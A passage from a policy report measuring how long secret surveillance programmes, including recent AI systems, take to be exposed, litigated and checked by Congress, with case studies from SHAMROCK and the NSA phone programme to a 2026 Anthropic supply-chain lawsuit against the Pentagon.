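| Until a federal appeals court ruled it unlawful | June 2013 | May 2015 | 23 |
| Until it stopped | May 2015 | November 2015 | 6 |
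| Total | | | 114 |

Discovery took three-quarters of the time. If the leak had come in half the time, the programme would have ended about 42 months earlier, compared with about 14 months if everyone had moved twice as fast after the leak. The middle stage combines access delay and decision delay, and includes the oversight board's report. Common Dreams (2015) noted that in early 2015 the government still had not carried out the report's main recommendation, to end the programme. The final six months depended partly on a new law as well as on the ruling.

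Counting from May 2006 understates the delay. Measured from October 2001, when the president's authorisations began, discovery took 140 of the programme's 169 months, or 83 percent.

The 85 months are best read as the time it took to get proof. On 11 May 2006, about two weeks before the first court order, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' phone calls with the help of telephone companies. Anyone who believed this report would date discovery to before the programme reached the court. The government would not confirm it, two of the companies denied it, and the newspaper later said that it could not establish that those two had contracts with the NSA. Snowden later supplied a copy of a secret court order, which the government could not dismiss and which gave courts and legislators much more to work with.

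Some people who could in principle have acted also knew much sooner:

- In June 1948 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal privately told the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees about the telegram arrangement, because he wanted Congress to make it clearly legal. The bill never reached a vote, partly because his department did not want an open debate.
- At least two attorneys general and two secretaries of defence knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international messages, and none of them stopped it.
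- White House officials and Hayden began briefing selected members of Congress on the post-2001 programme on 25 October 2001, three weeks after the first authorisation.
- The FISA court itself approved the phone programme, and renewed its approval about every 90 days.

By the strict definition of discovery delay, the delay was sometimes only weeks, or zero. Early notice made little difference, because the overseers who were told heard only the government's side and could not discuss it with anyone who might disagree. The FISA court had no procedure for inviting an outside lawyer to argue against an application. Former judges of the court told the oversight board that hearing opposing views would have greatly helped them to rule on whole new programmes. The court did not issue an opinion explaining why the phone programme was lawful until 29 August 2013, 12 weeks after the leak and more than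 seven years after first approving the programme. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but he could not tell them what that interpretation was.

A check can start working only after someone who is free to object finds out about a programme, so the periods given here end at public disclosure.

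### Why discovery takes so long

At first, people outside a secret programme don't know there is anything to look for. Once a case is in court, a judge can set deadlines and a party can complain about delay, but there is no such pressure until someone discovers the programme. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) records that when Senator Frank Church opened public hearings on the NSA in October 1975, he remarked that most Americans did not even know the agency's name.

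Agencies also limit what each person knows, so few people see a whole operation. Only the NSA's director, its deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for SHAMROCK. The manager who held that post from 1952 to 1970 did not know what the agency did with the telegrams, and neither did the couriers. Company employees in Washington thought they were giving the telegrams to the FBI. These limits also kept information from investigators. In 1975 the two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had only one staff member cleared to see its information, and neither had heard of any problem.

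Doubts about a programme's legality led officials to hide it more carefully. The Army noted at the time that each telegraph company told only two or three people about the programme, because the companies worried that they were breaking the law. The NSA guarded its watch-list reports more closely than much of its ordinary foreign intelligence because they concerned Americans, although most of the messages were personal and harmless. It left its own name off the reports, gave them no serial numbers and asked some recipients to return or destroy them within two weeks. If this pattern is general, the programmes that most need oversight also take the longest to come to light.

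Records can be incomplete even after a programme is discovered. The government found a file on SHAMROCK's origins in March 1976 and nine more documents a month later, when the committee was about to close. Snider found the timing highly suspicious but had no time left to look into it.

### What a worried employee can do

The main federal whistleblower statute excludes the intelligence agencies, so in 1998 Congress set up a separate channel for their employees and contractors. They can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions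 on how to contact the committees securely.

In principle, a concern can therefore reach Congress in 21 days, a far shorter wait than those in the table, but the executive branch can hold it up. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within the seven days, and Congress received it 44 days after it was filed, when the dispute was already public.

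The 1998 law gave intelligence employees no protection from retaliation. A presidential directive barred reprisals against them in 2012, and Congress put similar protection into statute in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. Snowden was a contractor in 2013, so he lacked these safeguards. None of them covers an employee who gives classified documents to a reporter. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped a Pentagon inquiry into waste at the agency and later spoke to a journalist, faced felony charges in 2010. The government dropped them the next year in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career.

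The legal channel works best for misconduct that superiors are hiding from Congress, and less well for programmes the government has already approved. If an NSA analyst had reported the phone programme in 2010, the intelligence committees would already have known about it, and the inspector general could reasonably have replied that a court had authorised it. When leaders in several branches have agreed to keep a questionable programme secret, the people who expose it tend to break the law, as Snowden and the Media burglars did. The burglars came forward only long after they could no longer be prosecuted.

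### The programmes nobody has found

These delays do not include programmes that are still secret. Nobody knows how many there are, but a simple model shows that leaving them out can matter a great deal.

Suppose that agencies start secret programmes at a steady rate for 50 years, and that each has a constant chance of coming to light, with an average delay of 20 years. After 50 years, about 63 percent will have become public. The average delay among those will be about 11 years, a little over half the true figure, because many of the slowest cases are still secret. Real programmes don't have a constant chance of discovery, and some are so minor that nobody would bother to leak them, but averaging only the known cases will still underestimate the delay.

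The effect is much stronger for recent programmes. In the same model, about 5 percent of programmes that began in the past two years will have become public, after an average of eight months. An observer who saw only those disclosures would think that secrets now come out in months, although nothing had changed.

### Do AI programmes surface sooner?

Several recent uses of AI did become public quickly:

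- In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers. The army had begun using its output widely in the first weeks of the war, about six months earlier.
- ICE received its face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in May 2025. The news site *404 Media* reported on it from leaked emails in late June, about a month later.
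- The *Wall Street Journal* reported the military's use of Claude in the Maduro operation in mid-February 2026, about six weeks afterwards.
- ICE's plan to share the app with local police leaked in June 2026, the same month that reporters found some forces already had it.

The longest of these delays is half a year, compared with four years for Stellar Wind. But the comparison is biased towards short delays for recent systems. If an agency began using an AI system in 2024, the measured delay can be no more than about two years so far, however well the agency hid it. Any system that will stay hidden until 2040 is missing from the list.

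Still, some AI programmes are probably harder to hide. Agencies often buy them from companies, which leaves contracts, budget requests and marketing material. They also tend to have many users. Maven has far more than the handful of people who ran SHAMROCK. People can usually see an officer scanning their face with a phone, but they couldn't tell that the NSA had copied their telegrams. These reasons don't apply to software that a small team builds and runs on data the agency already holds. Such software can search a whole population without a new contract and without the people searched noticing.

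The public may also know a system's name but little about how agencies use it. Even a complete inventory of ICE's tools would not show whom staff use each one on, or its error rate. The old programmes had this problem too, since nobody who learned of SHAMROCK in 1955 could have predicted the computer searches of 1964, but an AI model can change much more often.

*The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book by University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks, describes two black boxes in the use of AI for national security. The first is classification, which hides the work from the public. The second is the AI system itself, because even the officials who use it may not be able to follow how it reached its result. A leak can reveal a classified programme without revealing how its AI system reached its results.

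AI surveillance may be harder for whistleblowers to recognise and prove. An NSA employee who handled the watch lists could see the names of antiwar activists on them and recognise that something was wrong. If a model instead gives each traveller a risk score, and has learned to raise it for people who attend certain political meetings, the analyst sees only the score. She may never suspect anything, and if she does, she has no document that would persuade an inspector or a reporter. Investigators in the 1970s benefited from the FBI's habit of putting nearly everything in writing, including the reasons for each action, so one page with an unfamiliar codeword on it led Stern to the rest. A page naming an AI system would lead investigators to the contract and the instructions, but usually not to the reason the system picked out a particular person.

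AI does have one advantage for investigators. An outsider with the model and suitable data can test it on thousands of cases and look for a pattern its users never noticed, whereas nobody could rerun a 1969 analyst's judgements. But the outsider needs the version the agency was using at the time, along with its inputs and logs, and a leaker is unlikely to get all of that out of the building.

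## How long courts take, and where the time goes

Once a secret programme becomes public, someone usually sues quickly. In June 2013 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the bulk collection of phone records less than a week after the *Guardian* published the first document from Edward Snowden. Getting a judgment takes much longer, and the parties spend much of that time arguing about whether the court may hear the case. Judges ended several of the best-known American surveillance suits without deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

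| Case | What it challenged | Filed | Main ruling or end | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hepting v. AT&T* | AT&T's help with warrantless surveillance | January 2006 | October 2012 | 6 years 8 months | Congress gave the company immunity |
| *Clapper v. Amnesty International* | A 2008 law on intercepting foreigners' messages | July 2008 | February 2013 | 4 years 7 months | No standing |
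| *Jewel v. NSA* | Mass collection by the NSA | September 2008 | June 2022 | 13 years 9 months | No standing without secret evidence |
| *ACLU v. Clapper* | Phone records | June 2013 | May 2015 | 1 year 11 months | Unlawful, but no order to stop |
| *Klayman v. Obama* | Phone records | June 2013 | August 2015 | 2 years 2 months | Appeals court threw out an early win |
| *United States v. Moalin* | Phone records, in a criminal case | September 2013 | September 2020 | 7 years | Unlawful, but convictions stood |
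| *Bridges* (Wales) | Police face recognition | October 2018 | August 2020 | 1 year 10 months | Unlawful |
| SyRI (Netherlands) | Welfare-fraud software | March 2018 | February 2020 | 1 year 10 months | Unlawful |

### Proving that you were watched

A federal court can hear a case only if the person suing has standing. They must show that the practice they are challenging has injured them or is about to, and that a court order would help. This is easy in most lawsuits, but someone suing over secret surveillance has to prove that the government has surveilled them or is about to, which the government keeps hidden.

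In July 2008 Congress let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who regularly spoke to likely targets sued the same day. A trial judge dismissed their case in August 2009, an appeals court revived it in March 2011, and the Supreme Court ended it in February 2013 by five votes to four. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending" for someone to sue over it. He reasoned that before the plaintiffs were harmed, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use the new law instead of some other power, get the secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

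If each of the five events had an independent 90 percent chance of happening, all five would happen 59 percent of the time, so the plaintiffs could show that surveillance was likely and still lose. Some of them had paid for flights to talk to sources in person, but the Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might never happen.

The government had assured the Court that defendants could still challenge the law, because prosecutors had to tell them when using evidence from this surveillance. But the Justice Department wasn't telling defendants when evidence against them came from it indirectly, and only started doing so in October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

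Snowden's leak gave some people the proof that the *Amnesty* plaintiffs lacked. The secret order he copied applied to Verizon Business Network Services. The ACLU was a customer, so the appeals court in New York accepted that the NSA had its records. Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer who sued over the same programme, used Verizon Wireless, a different part of the company. In August 2015, more than two years into his case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that he had not adequately shown that the NSA collected his records.

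AI can make standing harder to prove. A traveller who keeps getting extra questions at the airport may suspect that a model has given her a high risk score, but to sue she has to show that the score exists and that it led to the questions. She could do that if the agency notified the people it flagged, but not every agency does this. The agency that decides asylum claims, for example, does not tell applicants when its text-analysis software flags them.

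### State secrets

The government can sometimes end a case even when the plaintiff has good evidence. Under the state-secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, a judge must exclude evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The case can then continue, but the judge dismisses it if the plaintiff needs the excluded evidence to prove the claim or the government needs it to defend itself.

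*Hepting* began with unusually strong evidence. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had documents describing a secret room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in January 2006. Six months later Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case on state-secrets grounds, because the government had already admitted that it was intercepting communications without warrants. The government and AT&T appealed, and the appeal was still undecided two years later, in July 2008, when Congress gave telecom companies immunity. Walker dismissed the case in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 2012.

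The immunity did not protect the government, so in September 2008 the EFF sued the NSA itself, in *Jewel*. Walker dismissed the case in January 2010 because the alleged harm fell on nearly everyone, and an appeals court revived it in December 2011. In 2013 a new judge, Jeffrey White, held that the surveillance statute let him examine secret evidence in private. He did so, concluded in 2019 that even ruling on whether the NSA had collected the plaintiffs' communications would endanger national security, and dismissed the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021. In March 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *FBI v. Fazaga* that the provision for private review did not displace the state-secrets privilege, so courts could no longer take White's approach. That June it declined to hear *Jewel*.

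In 2004 the government accidentally gave lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Islamic charity in Oregon, a classified document that appeared to show that the NSA had intercepted their calls. They sued in February 2006, but an appeals court held in November 2007 that they could not use the document or even their memories of it. They rebuilt the case from officials' public statements and won in March 2010. In August 2012 the appeals court reversed the judgment because Congress had never agreed to let people sue the government for damages under the part of the surveillance statute the plaintiffs relied on.

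The access delay, the time a court needs to obtain the facts, never ended in these cases. *Jewel* lasted almost 14 years, longer than the phone programme itself, without a public ruling on whether the NSA's collection as a whole was lawful.

### Early orders, stays and appeals

Judges can stop a practice before a case ends by issuing a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. They also weigh the public interest and the burden on the government, and this often favours the government when it claims that national security is at stake.

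Judge Richard Leon granted Klayman a preliminary injunction on 16 December 2013, six months after Klayman sued, and described the NSA's technology as "almost Orwellian". Leon suspended the order so that the government could appeal. The appeal took 20 months, and the NSA kept collecting records throughout.

Such a suspension, called a stay, can undo most of the benefit of a quick ruling. People who watched and filmed immigration agents in Minnesota won an injunction against retaliation in January 2026, about a month after they sued. An appeals court suspended it ten days later.

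The ACLU also asked for an injunction against the phone programme. Judge William Pauley refused in December 2013, 199 days after the ACLU sued and 11 days after Leon ruled the other way. The appeals court heard the case 249 days later and took another 247 days to rule. The appeal took up 496 of the 695 days between the lawsuit and the appeals ruling, or 71 percent. By then the government had acknowledged the programme, and the judges were mainly deciding what one section of a statute meant.

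Some of the time spent on an appeal is useful. The trial judge had upheld the programme, so without the appeal there would have been no ruling against it. But when an agency loses in the trial court and gets a stay, it can keep running the system during the appeal. If use doubles every quarter, as in the illustration at the start of the report, daily use would be about 100 times higher at the end of a 20-month stay than at the beginning.

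### Mootness and remedies

A court must dismiss a case as moot when no live dispute remains. If an agency stops doing what it is being sued over, the case continues unless the agency shows that it won't go back to the practice. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued the FBI in 2013 for placing him on the No Fly List. The government removed his name in 2016 and said it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. In March 2024, 11 years after he sued, the Supreme Court let the case continue, holding in *FBI v. Fikre* that this promise was too narrow to make it moot.

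Agencies replace AI models so often that a complaint about one model's errors may become moot before a judge considers it. But a challenge to the agency's legal power to run the search should still be valid after the model changes.

In October 2015 the appeals court in New York declined to decide whether the phone programme violated the Constitution, because the programme would end the next month. The question remained before the courts only because of a criminal case. In February 2013 a jury in San Diego had convicted Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver, and three other Somali men of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. After Snowden's leak, officials defending the programme cited Moalin's case as one of its successes, and that was how he learned that his phone records had played a part.

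Moalin asked for a new trial in September 2013. Classified evidence slowed the case, and the appeals court ruled on 2 September 2020, nearly five years after the bulk collection of phone records had ended. In *United States v. Moalin*, the court held that the collection had broken the surveillance statute and said it might have violated the Constitution. It upheld the convictions anyway because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

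Even a plaintiff who wins while the practice is still running may not get it stopped. In May 2015 the New York court ruled the phone programme unlawful but did not order the NSA to end it, because the law behind it was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what to do. In November 2015 Leon issued a second injunction in Klayman's case, but it covered only one new plaintiff and his law firm, both customers of the Verizon company known to be part of the programme. The government said it couldn't immediately remove one customer's records without shutting down the whole programme. The D.C. Circuit suspended the order after a week, with less than two weeks of the programme left to run.

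Since *CASA*, most injunctions must be about this narrow. An agency that can exclude individuals from a database will exclude the few who sue and keep searching everyone else. If an agency can't exclude them, even a narrow order would stop the whole system, so a judge will be more reluctant to issue it.

### South Wales and The Hague

European courts have ruled on legality more reliably in two well-known cases. South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017 to compare each face in a crowd with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. The system automatically deleted the scans of people who didn't match, so he had no record to show the court. The lack of a record could have ended the case in the United States, but South Wales Police did not contest his right to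 sue.

Bridges sued in October 2018 and lost in September 2019. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. Their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Their data-protection assessment was also inadequate, and they had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force scanned roughly 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018 alone.

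SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government data, such as tax, benefits and housing records, to flag people for fraud investigation. Its legal basis took effect in January 2014. Civil-rights organisations sued in March 2018, and a trade-union federation later joined them. Dutch law lets such organisations sue in the public interest, so they did not have to find someone whom SyRI had flagged. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The government did not appeal.

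The government's refusal to reveal how its system worked ended the plaintiffs' case in *Jewel*, but a similar refusal helped the plaintiffs win in The Hague. The Dutch government would not disclose SyRI's risk model, saying that people could use it to avoid detection. The court reasoned that nobody could check whether the system was reliable or discriminatory, and that a law allowing such secrecy did not protect people well enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, since welfare fraud and street policing are less sensitive than foreign intelligence.

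Both suits took about 22 months, almost the same as *ACLU v. Clapper*, so European judges were no faster than American ones once a court considered the legal question. Both European systems ran for years before anyone obtained a ruling. The European plaintiffs saved time by avoiding the preliminary disputes that prolonged *Amnesty* and *Jewel*.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A 2026 case about military AI moved much faster. After Anthropic rejected the "any lawful use" clause and kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply-chain risk. He used two statutes, each with its own process for court review, so Anthropic filed two cases on the same day.

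| 2026 | San Francisco: the defence procurement statute | Washington: the 2018 supply-chain statute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | Judge blocks the measures for now | |
| 8 April | | Court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
| 19 May | | Hearing |
| 27 August | Final ruling for Anthropic | |
| 25 September | | 2-1 ruling against Anthropic |
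| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued an injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her order neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

Her final ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also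 noted that a few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and that immediately after it, the department was still negotiating a contract with the company.

The appeals judges in Washington treated the dispute differently. When they refused to suspend the designation, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

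The same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. The 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that the company could change Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the department couldn't keep using an old one indefinitely.

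The D.C. Circuit judges rejected the free-speech claim because they found that the department had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions. The two courts interpreted much the same events in opposite ways, although the D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the other statute.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, summarizes her reasoning. She concluded from the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contract. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

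Her reading seems more workable. Every developer of a frontier model trains restrictions into it and changes them in each version, so the majority's reading would probably let the Secretary exclude any developer. The majority has a reasonable point that a commander cares whether the software works, not why it failed. But the department could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier, and nobody in either case denied that it was free to do so.

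The majority also excused how the department had acted. The statute normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, unless there is an urgent national security need. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March. The majority held that even if the department had been wrong to claim urgency, the error was harmless, because Anthropic later got a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind. On this reasoning, a court is unlikely to undo an exclusion just because the agency did not hear the supplier until afterwards.

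On 6 March the department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September. The D.C. Circuit ruled 23 days after that deadline. The department caused part of the delay by not rejecting Anthropic's request for reconsideration until 3 June, two weeks after the hearing. Anthropic then filed a second petition against that decision, and the judges combined the cases and took more written arguments until 3 August.

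The designation under the 2018 statute remains in force, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thought that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, *Lawfare*, 20 November). Three cases is a small sample, but the argument is plausible. Having two legal bases allowed the department to keep Anthropic out of its supply chain despite losing in one court.

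### Why a supplier moves faster

Anthropic got an appeals court ruling 200 days after filing, compared with 695 for the ACLU. Most of the difference came before the hearing. Anthropic waited 71 days for its hearing and the ACLU waited 448. The ACLU had to go through a trial court first, whereas the 2018 statute sends a supplier's challenge, which must be filed within 60 days, straight to the D.C. Circuit. The court also agreed to expedite Anthropic's case. After the hearing, the judges took 129 days to rule in Anthropic's case and 247 in the ACLU's.

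Anthropic also knew right away what it was challenging, because the president had announced the ban on social media and the department sent a formal notice by email. The company sued five days later. The phone programme, by contrast, went undiscovered for three-quarters of its life.

Anthropic's standing to sue was also not in doubt. It could name a partner that had dropped Claude, and it estimated in the San Francisco case that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) put the company's claimed losses in the billions of dollars. The main evidence was emails between the two sides, public statements and a short memorandum, so the case didn't depend on secret documents that the government could withhold.

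Money helped Anthropic, which could pay for two cases at once, and former officials, judges and trade associations filed briefs on its side. Money probably mattered less than notice from the government. The EFF and the ACLU have excellent lawyers and kept their surveillance cases going for years, but their clients had no letter from the government telling them what it had done to them.

The speed of Anthropic's case does little for people under surveillance, though. The two courts were deciding whether the government could punish a supplier. Nobody the military might watch or target was a party, and the judges didn't have to decide whether any such use was legal. Even if Anthropic wins, the department can still buy a model without those restrictions from another supplier. A supplier may also settle when it suits its business, and people under surveillance would have no say in the terms.

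### Two suits still in progress

In October 2025 three labour unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that the departments suppress lawful speech by monitoring social media for views the administration dislikes. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, according to EFF (2026), which presented the decision as a victory. The case took nearly a year to get that far, and the judge has yet to rule on whether the monitoring is legal. The unions' case rests on the fear that monitoring creates among their members. This is close to the argument that failed in *Amnesty*, so the government may well raise standing again on appeal. The unions have one advantage over the *Amnesty* plaintiffs, because officials have spoken publicly about checking foreigners' posts.

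In Maine, people who watch immigration agents at work are suing over the files that ICE keeps on observers. They may have better evidence than most surveillance plaintiffs because they can sometimes see an agent photographing them or their cars, but that doesn't tell them where the photographs go. The lawsuit has produced records on this point, which Kimery used to report that ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening. A suit can therefore be useful to legislators and reporters well before a judge decides it.

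### Does a late ruling still deter?

One defence of slow courts is that their rulings also govern later cases. *Moalin* came too late to stop the phone programme, but the next agency that wants to collect everyone's records has to take the ruling into account.

There is some evidence that court rulings can change government practice and may make later cases shorter. The NSA closed its watch lists about 16 months after the 1972 ruling on domestic wiretaps. *Moalin* held that prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence from foreign-intelligence surveillance, which could give more people the proof they need to challenge it. After the SyRI judgment, the Dutch government abandoned the system without appealing.

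How strongly a late ruling deters depends on what it costs the agency. Suppose a programme is worth *b* to an agency each month, and a court stops it after *T* months and imposes a penalty *F*. An agency that considers only its own interests will gain from starting the programme whenever

b × T > F

For the phone programme, *F* was close to zero. The NSA paid no fine, no official lost a job over the ruling, and prosecutors kept their convictions in *Moalin*. When there is no penalty, an agency gains from starting a programme even if it is certain to lose in court, and it gains more the longer the court takes. With the watch lists, by contrast, the government had already abandoned a prosecution because of them by the time the NSA gave them up.

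This model is too cynical about many officials, who follow the law because it is the law. Government lawyers also tend to advise against doing something a court has recently called illegal. Even a late ruling that carries no penalty matters to these officials and lawyers, as long as it clearly covers what the government is planning.

*Bridges* partly concerned faults the police could fix, such as vague rules and a poor assessment. South Wales Police revised its policies and later resumed using the cameras, and other forces expanded their own use. British police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, the *Guardian* reported, more than nine times the number South Wales scanned in 2017 and 2018. The ruling probably made the scanning more careful, but it did not reduce the amount.

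Late rulings in the government's favour have lasting effects too. *Amnesty* has made it harder to challenge secret surveillance since 2013, whether or not the surveillance is legal. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, an AI company that wants to limit how the military uses its model will know that the Pentagon can exclude it within days, and that a court may take more than six months to rule and then uphold the exclusion.

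## How long legislatures take, and what a sunset clause does

In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme was unlawful, but it left Congress to decide what should happen next. Congress can go further than a court, because it can ban a legal practice or set a date on which the power behind it ends. To do so, it usually has to pass a law. The president, whose agencies the law would restrain, must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

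### What Congress can compel

| Tool | Usual time | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Days | Nothing |
| Hearing | Weeks | Testimony and documents, if the committee issues a subpoena and can enforce it |
| Condition on spending | Up to a year | The agency must stop paying for a practice, or meet the condition first |
| Annual defence bill | About six months from committee to signature | Anything a statute can |
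| Separate statute | Two to three years in the surveillance cases below | A lasting change in what agencies may do |
| Sunset clause | Fixed in advance | The power ends unless Congress votes to keep it |

Committee leaders can write to an agency the day they hear of a problem, but the agency doesn't have to do what they ask. In March 2026 the FISA court issued a classified opinion approving another year of surveillance under Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages from American providers without individual warrants. At the end of April, as Congress was about to pass a short extension of the power, Senator Ron Wyden obtained a deal that would guarantee the opinion's release within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The guarantee was a letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee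 requested publication. The administration didn't publish the opinion. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that by late September the administration was also almost two weeks past a legal deadline to declassify it. In early December the opinion was still secret.

A committee can hold a hearing within weeks and subpoena a witness who refuses to come, but enforcing the subpoena can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. Witnesses who appear may mislead the committee. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew about the phone programme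 but could not contradict him in public, because it was classified. Snowden's leak revealed the programme three months later. Clapper then apologised, and nobody prosecuted him.

Spending bans are faster than most laws because Congress has to fund the government every year. One produced the quickest legislative check on an American surveillance project. In November 2002 newspapers described Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Congress restricted its funding in February 2003 and closed the office that ran it that September, ten months after the press reports. The system was still experimental, so few people depended on it. But a classified annex to the funding bill kept some of the tools for foreign intelligence, and a reporter later found that part of the work had moved to a research group based at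 the NSA.

The same tool came close to ending the phone programme. In July 2013, seven weeks after Snowden's first disclosure, the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment that would have cut off money for the bulk collection. If seven members had changed sides, it would have passed the House, though the Senate and the president would still have had to agree. The programme ran for another 28 months.

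Congress can put conditions on spending instead of banning it. A draft stopgap funding bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would let the Energy Department use a special funding authority only if the department and the White House budget office notify the spending committees at least three days before each use. Congress could require the same notice before each expansion of an AI search tool.

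The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, sets policy for the armed forces and often for the intelligence agencies. The president signed the 2026 bill on 18 December 2025, the 65th year in a row that Congress had passed one (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 bill in early June (Roll Call, 2026, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*). The full House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the two chambers were still negotiating in November. Congress can therefore have a law in place by December if a problem surfaces in January, but a problem that surfaces in late July will often have to wait for the next bill, about 17 months away.

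All of these tools need a majority to act against a programme. Under a sunset clause, by contrast, the power expires if Congress does nothing, and a president can't veto inaction. On paper, this makes a sunset clause the strongest check Congress has.

### From exposure to law

| Practice | Public from | Law | Delay | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA telegrams and watch lists | August 1975 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, October 1978 | 38 months | Required a court order for each target inside the United States |
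| Warrantless interception | December 2005 | Protect America Act, August 2007; FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | 20 and 31 months | Authorised much of the practice |
| Phone records | June 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, June 2015 | 24 months | Banned bulk collection and kept narrower access |

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) became law two and a half years after the Church Committee's final report. It created the FISA court and required the government to show probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. The NSA had already closed both programmes, so the act's purpose was to keep anyone from restarting them. The government also wanted to know whether a president could order such wiretaps without a warrant, a question the Supreme Court had declined to answer. Supporters of the act saw it as a way to settle the doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's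 *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

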